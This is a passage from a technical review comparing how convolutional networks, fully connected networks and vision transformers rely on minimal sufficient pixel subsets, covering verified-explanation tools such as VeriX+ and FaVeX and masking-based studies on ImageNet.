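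*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) comes closest to running this test on sufficient subsets. It used maps produced by learning which parts of an image to mask. The maps passed the test because they became less like the originals as more layers received random weights.

This test measures whether a map changes, so passing it does not show that a network must be trained before its explanations become coherent. An untrained convolutional network's subsets could differ completely from a trained network's and still be just as connected. Researchers would have to measure the coherence of the untrained network's subsets directly to find out what the architecture contributes.

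### Tests that could separate the causes

The permutation argument suggests training both kinds of network on shuffled digits, finding their minimal subsets and moving the pixels back to their original positions. An MLP's subsets should have the same spread and coherence as before. If local filters cause the connected strokes, the convolutional network's subsets should become scattered, because its filters now combine pixels from all over the digit. If the subsets stay connected, the digits themselves are the more likely cause.

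Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran the training half of this experiment but measured only accuracy. The convolutional network was similar to VGG-16, and the MLP consisted of that network's last fully connected layers.

| Dataset | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | MLP, original | MLP, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
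| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The MLP's accuracy hardly changed, as the theory predicts. MNIST is the best of the three datasets for testing subsets because the convolutional network still classified shuffled digits well. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy dropped by almost 32 percentage points, so a change in its subsets could be due to worse performance.

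A search with a fixed order would spoil this test. The procedure in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) tries to remove pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, so even an MLP's subsets could change after a pixel shuffle. Randomizing the search order and tie-breaking would avoid this problem.

Ivan reached 62% accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-10 with dilated filters that read a 4×4 grid of pixels spaced four apart. Using such filters on unshuffled digits would be a further test, because they would keep weight sharing but no longer combine adjacent pixels. If the connected strokes depend on filters that read adjacent pixels, the strokes should break up.

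Testing untrained networks requires a different threshold. With typical random weights, a network gives each digit a probability of roughly 0.1, so even the full image would not reach 0.7. The search could instead require a logit halfway between the logits for the masked and original images.

Another option is to train on random labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Their networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels, which means many of the training images would probably reach a high threshold. If a convolutional network trained this way still had connected subsets and an MLP did not, the difference could not come from learning what the digits look like.

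No published study seems to have run the shuffled-pixel test or the untrained-network test on minimal subsets. Carter and colleagues came closer to matching accuracy but did not match it fully. Stopping the convolutional network's training when it reaches the MLP's accuracy would make the two equal, but it may also leave the network less confident, which could affect the size of its subsets.

Testing a locally connected network as a third architecture would help identify which part of convolution matters. It reads small patches, as a convolutional network does, but learns separate weights for each position. If its subsets were as compact as those of a convolutional network with the same accuracy, locality would be enough to explain the effect without weight sharing.

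## Formally verified subsets on digits, traffic signs and natural images

Researchers have compared convolutional and fully connected networks on images other than digits, though they have not yet run the shuffled-pixel test. These comparisons use verified subsets. If the pixels in such a subset stay fixed, the predicted class provably cannot change when the other pixels change by up to ε. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of network with their program VeriX+ in 2024. The convolutional network's subsets were 44% smaller than the fully connected network's on MNIST, but 7% larger on traffic signs and 19% larger on CIFAR-10.

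The size of a subset depends on more than architecture. The order in which a program tries the pixels, how the network was trained and the power of the verifier can each change it by more than 7%.

### Freeing pixels with a verifier

VeriX+ improves on VeriX, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban later built the faster FaVeX. All three programs try to free pixels one at a time or in batches, starting with the least influential. They free a pixel only if a verifier proves that no permitted combination of changes to it and the pixels already freed alters the predicted class. The pixels still fixed at the end form the subset.

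To prove that a set of pixels is sufficient, the verifier calculates the range of values that each unit could take, layer by layer. If two free pixels both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that subtracts one from the other lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The proof is complete if the output ranges guarantee that the predicted class scores higher than every other class. The ranges are often too wide to guarantee this, because the calculation doesn't account for many units depending on the same pixels.

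The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero and one where it outputs its total. Each case has narrower ranges, and the verifier can split it again if necessary. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban call this strategy branch-and-bound. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to about a million combinations of cases, and each additional ReLU doubles that maximum. The verifier also searches for a counterexample, a permitted image that the network puts in a different class. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within its time limit, it stops without an answer.

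### An example with eight pixels

Suppose an image has eight pixels and the predicted class leads the runner-up by 10 points. Changing each pixel within ε can reduce the lead by at most 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 points, respectively. These reductions add up, so a group of pixels can be free as long as its total is below 10.

VeriX checks the pixels one at a time. Freeing pixels 1 to 6 can remove at most 9 points in total, so VeriX frees all six. Freeing pixel 7 as well would raise that maximum to 14, and freeing pixel 8 instead would raise it to 15, so both stay fixed. The subset is {7, 8}, and finding it takes eight checks.

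VeriX+ can find the same subset in six checks using binary search, which tests half of the remaining pixels at once and splits any half that fails.

| Check | Pixels tested | Largest loss, including free pixels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 4 | Free all four |
| 2 | 5–8 | 20 | Split |
| 3 | 5–6 | 9 | Free both |
| 4 | 7–8 | 20 | Split |
| 5 | 7 | 14 | Keep 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 15 | Keep 8 |

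The time saving is much larger when long runs of pixels can be left free. For the convolutional network on MNIST, Wu and colleagues reduced the average time per image from 439 to 46 seconds. Most of this reduction came from binary search and a little from testing the most likely rival classes first, neither of which affects the subset.

Suppose the verifier times out on check 3. The program splits the pair and frees pixel 5, but the verifier times out again on pixel 6, so pixel 6 stays fixed. The checks on pixels 7 and 8 still fail, with totals of 11 and 12. The resulting set, {6, 7, 8}, is sufficient but not minimal.

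For such cases, FaVeX can compute what De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban call a verifier-optimal explanation. It marks pixel 6 as unknown but lets it vary while testing the remaining pixels. The verifier then finds counterexamples for pixels 7 and 8, with totals of 14 and 15. The subset still has three pixels, but two now have known counterexamples and one is undecided.

This option can also make the subset larger. In a nine-feature example from De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, the standard procedure times out on features 7 and 9 and returns {6, 7, 9}. When feature 7 is allowed to vary, the verifier finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9, and the result is {6, 7, 8, 9}. Leaving an undecided feature free lets the verifier search more inputs for counterexamples, but it also makes the remaining features harder to free.

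### How the programs rank pixels

VeriX ranks pixels by changing each one and measuring the effect on the network's confidence. It sets the pixel to zero for traffic signs but reverses its brightness for digits, because setting a black pixel to zero would have no effect. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues found that subsets averaged 181 pixels with this ranking, compared with 294 with random orders.

Reversing a pixel is a much larger change than the 5% the verifier allows. VeriX+ therefore varies one pixel at a time by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. Pixels that leave this bound high come first in the order because they are the most likely to be harmless.

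FaVeX instead ranks pixels using a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over its closest rival. If changing a pixel can lower the predicted class's score by 1 point and raise a rival's by 3, the lead can shrink by 4 points, but the VeriX+ ranking counts only the 1-point drop. The difference is modest in practice. For the same fully connected network on CIFAR-10, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban found sufficient sets averaging 204 pixels with their order and 223 with the VeriX+ order.

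VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an algorithm from constraint solving. If the first half of a group cannot be freed, QuickXplain tests the second half before returning to the first. It may therefore free pixels in a different order from binary search and reach a different subset, usually a slightly smaller one. For an MNIST image, it needs between 10 and 1,566 checks, depending on how many pixels must stay in the subset.

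### The sizes on three datasets

The main comparison uses the VeriX+ order with QuickXplain. Wu and colleagues averaged the subset sizes over the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out images where no permitted change could alter the class. The percentages below are shares of an image's total pixels, which number 784 for MNIST and 1,024 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | ε | Fully connected | Convolutional | Convolutional relative to fully connected |
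|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 179.0 (22.8%) | 100.6 (12.8%) | 44% smaller |
| GTSRB | 1% | 333.4 (32.6%) | 355.3 (34.7%) | 7% larger |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 465.7 (45.5%) | 552.8 (54.0%) | 19% larger |

The MNIST averages match those in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, which evidently describes the same experiment, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

The sizes for digits and traffic signs are not directly comparable, because ε is five times as large for digits. At 1%, many digits might have an empty subset. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten 0 for which every pixel can be free at that setting. The difference in ε also makes it harder to explain why the result reverses. The convolutional network might need fewer pixels on MNIST because the images are digits, or because the permitted changes are larger. Running MNIST at 1%, or traffic signs at 5%, would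 help separate these explanations, but the study does not include either run.

The direction of the difference is more robust than its size. Wu and colleagues also report results for the older VeriX order and for searches without QuickXplain. Each cell in the table below gives the fully connected average, then the convolutional average.

| Order and search | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
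| VeriX order, one by one | 186.7 / 105.7 | 529.4 / 569.0 | 588.9 / 664.8 |
| VeriX order, QuickXplain | 186.3 / 105.7 | 485.0 / 506.0 | 582.4 / 652.9 |
| VeriX+ order, one by one | 179.5 / 100.8 | 333.6 / 355.8 | 465.8 / 553.5 |
| VeriX+ order, QuickXplain | 179.0 / 100.6 | 333.4 / 355.3 | 465.7 / 552.8 |

In every row, the convolutional network has smaller subsets than the fully connected one on MNIST and larger ones on the other two datasets. But on traffic signs the networks differ by only 22 pixels in the final row, while changing the order in the one-by-one search reduces the fully connected average by about 196. The paper gives no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether a 22-pixel gap over at most 100 images is more than chance, though the 78-pixel gap on MNIST is much more convincing.

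Wu and colleagues calculated the VeriX+ order with one software package for fully connected networks and another for convolutional networks. They explain that the first gives tighter bounds, which lead to smaller subsets. This favours the fully connected networks and could account for part of their advantage on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. It can't account for all of it, because the VeriX order uses neither package and gives the same ranking.

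Both orders could still work better for one architecture than the other. Wu and colleagues speculate that their MNIST subsets are already close to the minimum size, because the new order hardly shrank them. That is plausible, but two orders can also produce similarly sized subsets that are both well above the minimum size.

*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) calculates a lower bound on the size of the minimum sufficient subset, which limits how much larger than the minimum a given subset can be. If changing one pixel alone can alter the class, every sufficient subset must contain that pixel. If changing two pixels together can alter the class, but changing either alone cannot, every sufficient subset must contain at least one of them. The bound is the number of single pixels plus the fewest other pixels needed to include at least one from every pair. If the bound is 5 and a subset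 has 7 pixels, the subset is at most 1.4 times the minimum size.

Bassan and Katz allow pixels to take any value in their range. With ε at 1% or 5%, few single pixels or pairs of pixels could change the predicted class, so the bound would probably be too low to be useful for the VeriX+ networks.

### What the convolutional networks compute

Both the fully connected and the convolutional networks in the VeriX+ study are tiny. The convolutional ones have two convolutional layers with four filters each, followed by a hidden layer of 20 units. For traffic signs, the convolutional network has roughly 4,300 weights and the fully connected one about 30,900. In Carter and colleagues' study of digits, the convolutional network had more weights than the fully connected one.

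A more serious problem is that the tables of Wu and colleagues list a ReLU after the hidden layer but no activation after either convolution. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban describe this earlier work as covering networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, which is consistent with the convolutions having no activation. If a ReLU also followed each convolution, the MNIST network would have 840 ReLUs.

If the tables are right, the convolutional layers are linear, so they merge with the hidden layer into a single weighted sum of pixels for each hidden unit. The whole network is then equivalent to a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 20 units, except that its first-layer weights are restricted. On MNIST, each unit's weights must be built from four small templates repeated over a 6×6 grid, although each copy can have a different strength.

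Local filters can favour neighbouring pixels when a nonlinearity follows them, but the convolutional networks in the VeriX+ comparison apparently have none between the filters and the hidden layer. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of two small fully connected networks, one with restricted weights, than to a test of ordinary convolutional networks. It gives little reason to expect an ordinary convolutional network to need more pixels than an MLP to recognise traffic signs.

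### Accuracy and excluded images

The convolutional network is more accurate than the fully connected one, by 2.5 percentage points on MNIST and 4.4 points on traffic signs. This could affect the average subset sizes, because misclassified images tend to have larger subsets and the main comparison does not appear to exclude them. For the fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues report an average of 177 pixels for correctly classified images and 399 for misclassified ones.

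Classification errors should have little effect on the MNIST comparison. If they add the same number of pixels for both networks, the difference in accuracy accounts for about six pixels of the 78-pixel difference between them. On traffic signs, errors would tend to inflate the fully connected network's average more, so they cannot explain why the convolutional network's average is larger.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to judge because Wu and colleagues give no accuracies for those networks. Ivan's much larger fully connected network was right only 59% of the time. A network with two layers of ten units would probably do worse, so a large share of its subsets may explain incorrect predictions.

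The two averages for each dataset may also cover different images, because each excludes images whose predicted class survives every permitted change, and these may differ between the networks. In a separate sample, the fully connected MNIST network was this robust on 4% of the correctly classified images. The paper gives no such figure for the convolutional network. If that network was this robust on many more images, its average excludes its easiest cases and understates its advantage on digits.

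### The effect of adversarial training

An experiment with a single architecture shows how much training can matter. Wu and colleagues used adversarial training on a second fully connected MNIST network with the same layers as the first. After each pass through the training data, they slightly altered half of the images to mislead the network, then added the altered images to the training set.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
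|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal test images | 93.76% | 92.85% |
| Accuracy on altered test images | 23.66% | 82.66% |
| Correct images robust to every permitted change | 4% | 52.3% |
| Average subset for the other correct images | 177.2 pixels | 128.2 pixels |

Adversarial training reduced the average subset by 49 pixels, or 28%, without any change in architecture. That is more than twice the gap between architectures on traffic signs and over 60% of the gap on MNIST. The real effect is larger, because the average excludes more than half of the images for the adversarially trained network. Counting each excluded image as a subset of zero pixels, the average falls from 170 to 61 pixels, or 64%.

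Wu and colleagues suggest that the network needs fewer pixels because it learned which ones contain the key information. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that adversarial training makes the output less sensitive to small changes, and a verified subset measures this sensitivity directly. If each pixel in the eight-pixel example had half the effect, the first seven would together take away only 7 points and could all be free. The subset would shrink from {7, 8} to {8}, even though the relative importance of the pixels would be the same.

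The difference between architectures on MNIST could have a similar cause. Even if two networks respond to the same strokes, the one whose output changes less when pixels vary by 5% will have smaller verified subsets. None of these studies tests this explanation by comparing networks matched for robustness.

### How an undecided verifier enlarges a subset

Wu and colleagues measured this effect directly in the VeriX experiments. Using the same networks and pixel order, they computed subsets once with a complete verifier, which can always reach an answer given enough time, and again with DeepPoly, a faster method that calculates bounds without splitting the problem into cases.

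| Dataset | ε | Complete verifier | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 180.6 | 330.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | 357.0 | 385.2 |

On MNIST, the weaker verifier increased the average subset size by 83%. The increase was only 8% on traffic signs because, as Wu and colleagues explain, simple bounds are often enough when ε is so small. That is still slightly more than the gap between the two VeriX+ networks on traffic signs.

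Convolutional networks are at greater risk of this because they usually take longer to verify. Wu and colleagues timed checks on small networks at an ε of 3%. On MNIST, a check took an average of 0.013 seconds for a fully connected network and 0.484 seconds for a convolutional one. On traffic signs, the averages were 0.091 and 1.574 seconds.

Time-outs probably had little effect on the main VeriX+ results, though. VeriX allowed 300 seconds per check. If VeriX+ used the same limit, the average of 330 seconds per image for the convolutional network on traffic signs could include only about one time-out, and the average of 482 seconds on CIFAR-10 could include one or two. These are far too few to explain gaps of 22 and 87 pixels.

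### Larger convolutional networks

Time-outs become the main problem in networks of more realistic size. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban applied FaVeX to CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network taken from research on training networks for provable robustness. It has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. They also trained CNN-3, a three-layer version with about a tenth as many ReLUs. They limited each check to 60 seconds.

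With the standard procedure, the average MNIST subset for CNN-7 had 452 pixels, or 58% of the image. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels. Each was included because the verifier ran out of time, after about four hours of computation per image.

The table compares the standard procedure with the verifier-optimal one, which leaves undecided pixels free.

| Network and dataset | ε | Standard subset | Verifier-optimal subset | With a counterexample | Undecided |
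|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 247.8 | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461.0 | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452.0 | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 730.7 | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 |

The standard procedure found no counterexamples in any of the four experiments. Leaving undecided pixels free produced hundreds and took much less time. For CNN-7 on MNIST, the average time fell from about four hours to 74 minutes.

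A counterexample in this table does not prove that its pixel belongs in a minimal subset, because the undecided pixels were also free to change. If a better verifier showed that all the undecided pixels can safely vary together, the pixels with counterexamples would form a minimal subset by themselves. For CNN-7 on MNIST, that subset would average 207 pixels, less than half of the 452 from the standard procedure. If the verifier could not show this, the minimal subset would have to include other pixels, so its true size remains unknown.

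The pixels with counterexamples may also be easier to interpret. In one MNIST image that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban show, the standard subset covers much of the picture, while the pixels with counterexamples suggest a recognisable change from one digit to another. However, which pixels remain undecided depends partly on how the pixels are ranked. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, ranking by different bounds changed the average number with counterexamples from 467 to 513 but hardly changed the total.

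### Why the FaVeX results do not settle the comparison

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban also tested two fully connected networks with two hidden layers each, one with ten units per layer and the other with 50. Each average covers 100 images.

| Dataset | 10 units per layer | 50 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.9 (ε = 0.1) | 82.7 (ε = 0.2) |
| GTSRB | 352.3 (ε = 0.05) | 287.0 (ε = 0.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | Not reported | 204.2 (ε = 2/255) |

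The fully connected networks' subsets look much smaller than those of CNN-3 and CNN-7, even on MNIST, where VeriX+ found the opposite. But no dataset has results for both types of network at the same ε. The convolutional networks were also trained to be robust, while the fully connected ones had ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The averages for CNN-3 cover ten images and those for CNN-7 only three. There are no convolutional results for traffic signs.

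The closest comparison is between the wider fully connected network on MNIST, with 82.7 pixels at an ε of 0.2, and CNN-3, with 247.8 at 0.25. CNN-3's subsets are about three times as large, although robust training should make them smaller. The absence of counterexamples suggests that the difference is due at least as much to the verifier's difficulty with CNN-3 as to the number of pixels the network depends on.

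The results are more useful for comparing networks of the same kind. On traffic signs, the wider fully connected network needs 65 fewer pixels than the narrower one, even though its ε is twice as large. A larger ε can only make pixels harder to free, so the difference would probably be greater if both networks used the same ε. Width can therefore matter more on this dataset than the difference VeriX+ found between architectures.

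The order has an even larger effect. For the wider network on traffic signs, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report an average of 852 pixels with the VeriX order and 287 with their own, using the same images and ε.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, also criticise VeriX for depending heavily on the order in which it tests pixels, and point out that VeriX+ has not been evaluated on deep networks. Their method uses a logical solver, rather than testing pixels one by one, to derive a general condition on the image that guarantees the class. This condition can describe relationships between pixels. But the networks in their experiments are fully connected, and a logical condition has no obvious size in pixels, so their results do not add to the comparison between architectures.

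### Where the verified pixels lie

None of these studies measures spread or coherence by architecture. VeriX+ reports the number of pixels and the time taken, and FaVeX also reports the number of pixels with counterexamples. The evidence about shape consists of example pictures and a few remarks about them, including VeriX's comment that subsets for convolutional networks on MNIST look less scattered.

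Wu and colleagues also contrast the fully connected network's MNIST subsets, which extend into the background, with a convolutional network's traffic-sign subsets, which mostly stay inside the sign. Both the network and the dataset differ, so this comparison is weak evidence about architecture. The dataset probably matters more, since their other MNIST networks also had scattered subsets.

The order can affect a subset's shape as well as its size. Wu and colleagues show a 30 mph sign classified by the fully connected network. The VeriX subset has 276 pixels, many of them scattered around the background, while the VeriX+ subset has 117, mostly around the number 30. Both subsets come from the same network and image, but a reader might conclude from the first alone that the network relies on the background, and from the second alone that it reads the number.

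Large subsets also make coherence harder to judge by eye. The convolutional network keeps 54% of the pixels on CIFAR-10. If pixels that touch at a corner count as connected, a random selection of that size would nearly always form one dominant piece. A connected subset of this size is therefore evidence that the network relies on connected features only if it is clearly more compact than a random one. The code for VeriX and FaVeX is public, so other researchers could make this comparison by recomputing the subsets.

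## Convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and vision transformers on ImageNet

ImageNet photographs at the usual size have 49 times as many pixels as the traffic sign images in the verified comparisons, and most networks that classify such photographs are too large to verify. Researchers therefore test sufficiency by masking pixels. Two studies have compared architectures this way, and their results for vision transformers appear to conflict.

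*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) found that ordinary transformers need slightly more of the image than ResNet50. Kelly and colleagues found that most of the transformers they tested need less of it than ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet50. Both studies found fairly small subsets for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows much of its design from transformers.

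### Beam search over 49 patches

Jiang and colleagues took their search method from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced structured attention graphs. The method divides each image into a 7×7 grid, so each patch of a 224×224 photograph has 1,024 pixels, or about 2% of the image. A combination of patches is sufficient if the network gives the original class at least 90% of the probability it gave for the full image.

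The method fills the hidden patches with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, which removes detail without adding artificial edges. It also slightly rounds the corners of the visible patches to avoid such edges.

The grid has about 563 trillion possible combinations, so the program uses beam search, which follows only a few promising ones at a time. Jiang and colleagues followed five:

1. A saliency map gives each patch a rough score, and the search starts from the five highest-scoring patches.
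2. The program extends each combination with high-scoring patches it doesn't yet contain. Shitole and colleagues tried 15 for each, which would give 75 candidates here.
3. The network classifies every candidate, and the program keeps the five with the highest probability for the original class.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until the combinations reach the 90% threshold.

Unlike Carter and colleagues' backward search on digits, this search can miss patches that help only in combination. Following five combinations at once reduces that risk.

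Shitole and colleagues first applied the method to VGG, an older convolutional network, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80% of them. When they took patches in order of importance from a standard saliency map, ten patches were enough for only about 50%. They also found about two sufficient sets per photograph with no patch in common, and four to five when two sets could share one patch.

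### Patches needed by 13 networks

Jiang and colleagues ran the search on the first 5,000 validation photographs. Most of their networks have 19 to 28 million weights and accuracies between 76% and 82%. VGG19 is the exception in size, with 144 million weights. The table shows eight of the 13 networks.

| Network | Type | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.17 |
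| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.28 |
| ResNet50-C2 | ResNet50 with newer training | 11.0 | 5.94 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Modernised convolutional | 10.3 | 6.14 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.01 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.72 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.77 |
| LeViT-256 | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.50 |

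Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another network, reduced DeiT-S's sets by almost two patches. Newer training methods, which alter the training images more heavily, reduced ResNet50's sets by 0.9 to 1.3 patches. Both effects are larger than the difference between ResNet50 and Swin-T, which is 0.73 patches, or 1.5% of the image. On this evidence, training affects set size at least as much as the choice between convolution and attention.

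Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the larger differences. Jiang and colleagues trained several networks three times each and found averages of 8.20 patches for Swin-T (standard deviation 0.07), 5.72 for distilled DeiT-S (0.21) and 5.99 for a second ResNet50 with newer training (0.13). The digit comparison had no repeated runs to control for this variation. Jiang and colleagues didn't repeat the training of the older ResNet50, however, so its small difference from the transformers is less certain.

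Although the averages differed, all the networks needed sets of similar size on many photographs. Newer convolutional networks and distilled transformers could classify up to 20% of images from two patches, compared with about 10% for ordinary transformers.

### Compositional and disjunctive networks

Jiang and colleagues then deleted patches from a minimal set one at a time to measure how quickly confidence falls, stopping when the probability of the class fell below half its full-image value. They call the resulting smaller combinations of patches sub-explanations.

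Suppose a network needs eight patches to reach 90% of its original confidence. If it keeps 80% after losing one patch and 70% after losing two, many parts of the image contribute gradually to the decision. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional. If losing one patch cuts confidence to 20%, the patches act more like a logical AND. Such a network can still handle an obstruction if it has several alternative sets of patches that are each sufficient. They call this behaviour disjunctive, because the alternatives act like a logical OR.

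ResNet50 averaged 297 sub-explanations per image that kept at least half the original confidence. Swin-T averaged 7,268 and DeiT-S 2,408, but distilled DeiT-S averaged only 468. ConvNeXt-T had many small minimal sets, like the newer ResNets, but it also averaged 5,360 sub-explanations, like Swin-T and DeiT-S. A network can therefore classify an image confidently from a small part of it and still lose confidence slowly as some of that part is removed.

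These counts need careful interpretation because larger sets have many more subsets. A set of six patches has 62 smaller non-empty subsets, and a set of eight has 254. Ten sets of six patches could provide at most 620, far below ConvNeXt-T's average. A minority of photographs with much larger sets must account for most of the total, unless the program counted the same subset several times. Set size alone probably doesn't explain the contrast, because ResNet50-C1, another ResNet50 with newer training, has slightly larger sets than ConvNeXt-T but only 592 sub-explanations.

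### Normalisation and receptive fields

Jiang and colleagues changed ConvNeXt's parts one at a time to find out what makes it compositional. They first reduced its filters from 7×7 to 3×3, which narrows the receptive field. They then changed its normalisation, the step that rescales numbers between layers to keep training stable.

ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel (the set of responses from one filter) separately, using statistics from many images. ConvNeXt and most transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the channels of a single image together, so a very strong response in one channel reduces the others. Group normalisation does this within groups of channels.

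| Version of ConvNeXt-T | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| 3×3 filters, layer normalisation | 9.3 | 6.56 | 3,090 |
| 3×3 filters, group normalisation | 6.6 | 7.96 | 7,477 |
| 3×3 filters, batch normalisation | 9.3 | 6.50 | 673 |

Smaller filters reduced the number of sub-explanations by 42%, and switching from layer to batch normalisation removed 78% of the rest. In Swin-T, smaller attention windows similarly reduced the number from 7,268 to 4,276, and batch normalisation reduced it further to 943. No version's accuracy changed by much more than one percentage point.

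Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very strong channels dominate the decision. If those channels depend on one patch, removing it sharply lowers confidence. As evidence, they show that the strongest channels stand out much more in the versions with batch normalisation. However, distilled DeiT-S has few sub-explanations despite its layer normalisation, so training can produce the same effect without batch normalisation.

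In this experiment, normalisation is a good explanation of how gradually the networks lose confidence, but not of how much of the image they need. With 3×3 filters, ConvNeXt-T needs 6.56 patches with layer normalisation and 6.50 with batch normalisation. Group normalisation increases this to 7.96, although it affects sub-explanations in much the same way as layer normalisation. Narrowing the receptive field had no consistent effect on set size, as it made ConvNeXt-T's sets slightly larger but reduced Swin-T's from 8.01 to 7.46 patches.

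### Cross-testing

In a separate experiment called cross-testing, Jiang and colleagues examined whether different networks use the same parts of a photograph. They made a heat map with one network, then showed the photograph to another, starting from a blurred copy and revealing the pixels in the order given by the map. The insertion score *s* is the average probability of the class over this process. They rescaled it to allow for differences in confidence:

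$$\bar{s} = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

Here *b* is the network's average probability for fully blurred images and *t* is its average for the originals. A score near 1 means the most important pixels restore nearly all the confidence very early.

Networks scored highest on their own maps, at 0.94 for VGG19 and 0.95 for ConvNeXt-T. VGG19's maps scored 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T's maps scored only 0.65 on VGG19. Jiang and colleagues infer that older convolutional networks use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. That fits the asymmetry, but VGG19 may simply be worse at classifying partly blurred photographs, whichever network chose the visible pixels.

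Swin-T's insertion score was about 0.87 with maps from separately trained copies of itself and between 0.75 and 0.84 with maps from other architectures, so sharing an architecture seems to help a little. Carter and colleagues found no advantage from a shared architecture on CIFAR-10, but they tested only the top 5% of pixels. The insertion score includes stages at which most of the image is visible, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a minimal subset from one network would be sufficient for another.

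### How ReX ranks pixels

Kelly and colleagues used ReX, which starts from four random rectangles instead of a fixed grid and runs the network on combinations of them, setting all other pixels to zero. There are 15 combinations, but ReX already has the result for the full image, so it needs 14 runs.

ReX gives each rectangle a responsibility score of 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest minimal combination that contains it and keeps the class. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a rectangle that is enough alone scores 1, while each rectangle in a combination of five scores 1/5. A rectangle in no minimal combination scores 0.

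Suppose showing the top-left and bottom-left rectangles together preserves the class, but showing either one alone does not. Each scores 1/2, and the two on the right score 0. ReX then cuts the top-left rectangle into four smaller ones and tests those while the bottom-left one stays visible. It does the same for the bottom-left rectangle with the top-left one visible. By default, it continues with only the smallest successful combination at each stage, which saves time but can leave other evidence unexplored.

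ReX stops dividing when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four parts have the same score. It shares each rectangle's score equally among its pixels and combines the scores from all its starting divisions. It then adds pixels to an image of zeros in order of score until the classifier predicts the original class again. Chockler and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes about six seconds per image.

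The final step never removes a pixel, so a poor ranking makes the subset larger. If ReX ranked pixels better for some architectures than for others, it could create a false difference in subset size between them. Chockler and colleagues also applied the same final step to rankings from seven other methods, which helps check for this problem. On ImageNet, the transformer ViT-B/32 needed more pixels than ResNet50 with seven of the eight rankings, and ConvNeXt-Large needed the fewest with all eight. ReX's ranking alone therefore does not explain the order of these three networks.

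### Subset sizes in 15 larger networks

Kelly and colleagues compared three networks from each of five families, using 500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and 500 from its test set. The EVA networks are specially pretrained vision transformers, the largest of which has over a billion weights. Inception is an older convolutional design that applies filters of several sizes in parallel. The areas below are averages over the validation photographs.

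| Family | Average share of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | Huge v1 5.0%, Huge v2 6.5%, Large 8.1% | 88–89% |
| EVA | Giant 5.4%, Large V1 6.6%, Large V2 7.0% | 89% |
| ViT | Large 9.9%, Huge V2 10.3%, Huge V1 15.6% | 87–90% |
| ResNet152 | D 13.4%, A1 14.2%, A2 14.4% | 83–84% |
| Inception | V4 23.0%, V3 23.9%, Inception-ResNet V2 25.0% | 80–84% |

The test photographs gave almost the same averages, differing by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the choice of images had little effect.

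Kelly and colleagues compared the families with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the subset sizes together and checks whether some groups rank consistently higher than others. It gave strong evidence of a difference (H = 1,176, *p* < 0.001). They also used a Friedman test, which ranks the networks separately for each image, and found differences within every family except Inception.

The *p*-value is small because there are many photographs, but each architecture has only three networks. More photographs would make the averages for these 15 networks more precise, but wouldn't show whether another ViT would have subsets of 10% or 16%. The difference between the highest and lowest ViT is already larger than the difference between the ResNets and either of them. The families with small subsets are also more accurate than the ResNets and Inception networks. Misclassified images have slightly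 larger subsets, but that effect is far too small to explain a difference between 5% and 24%.

#### Overlap and location

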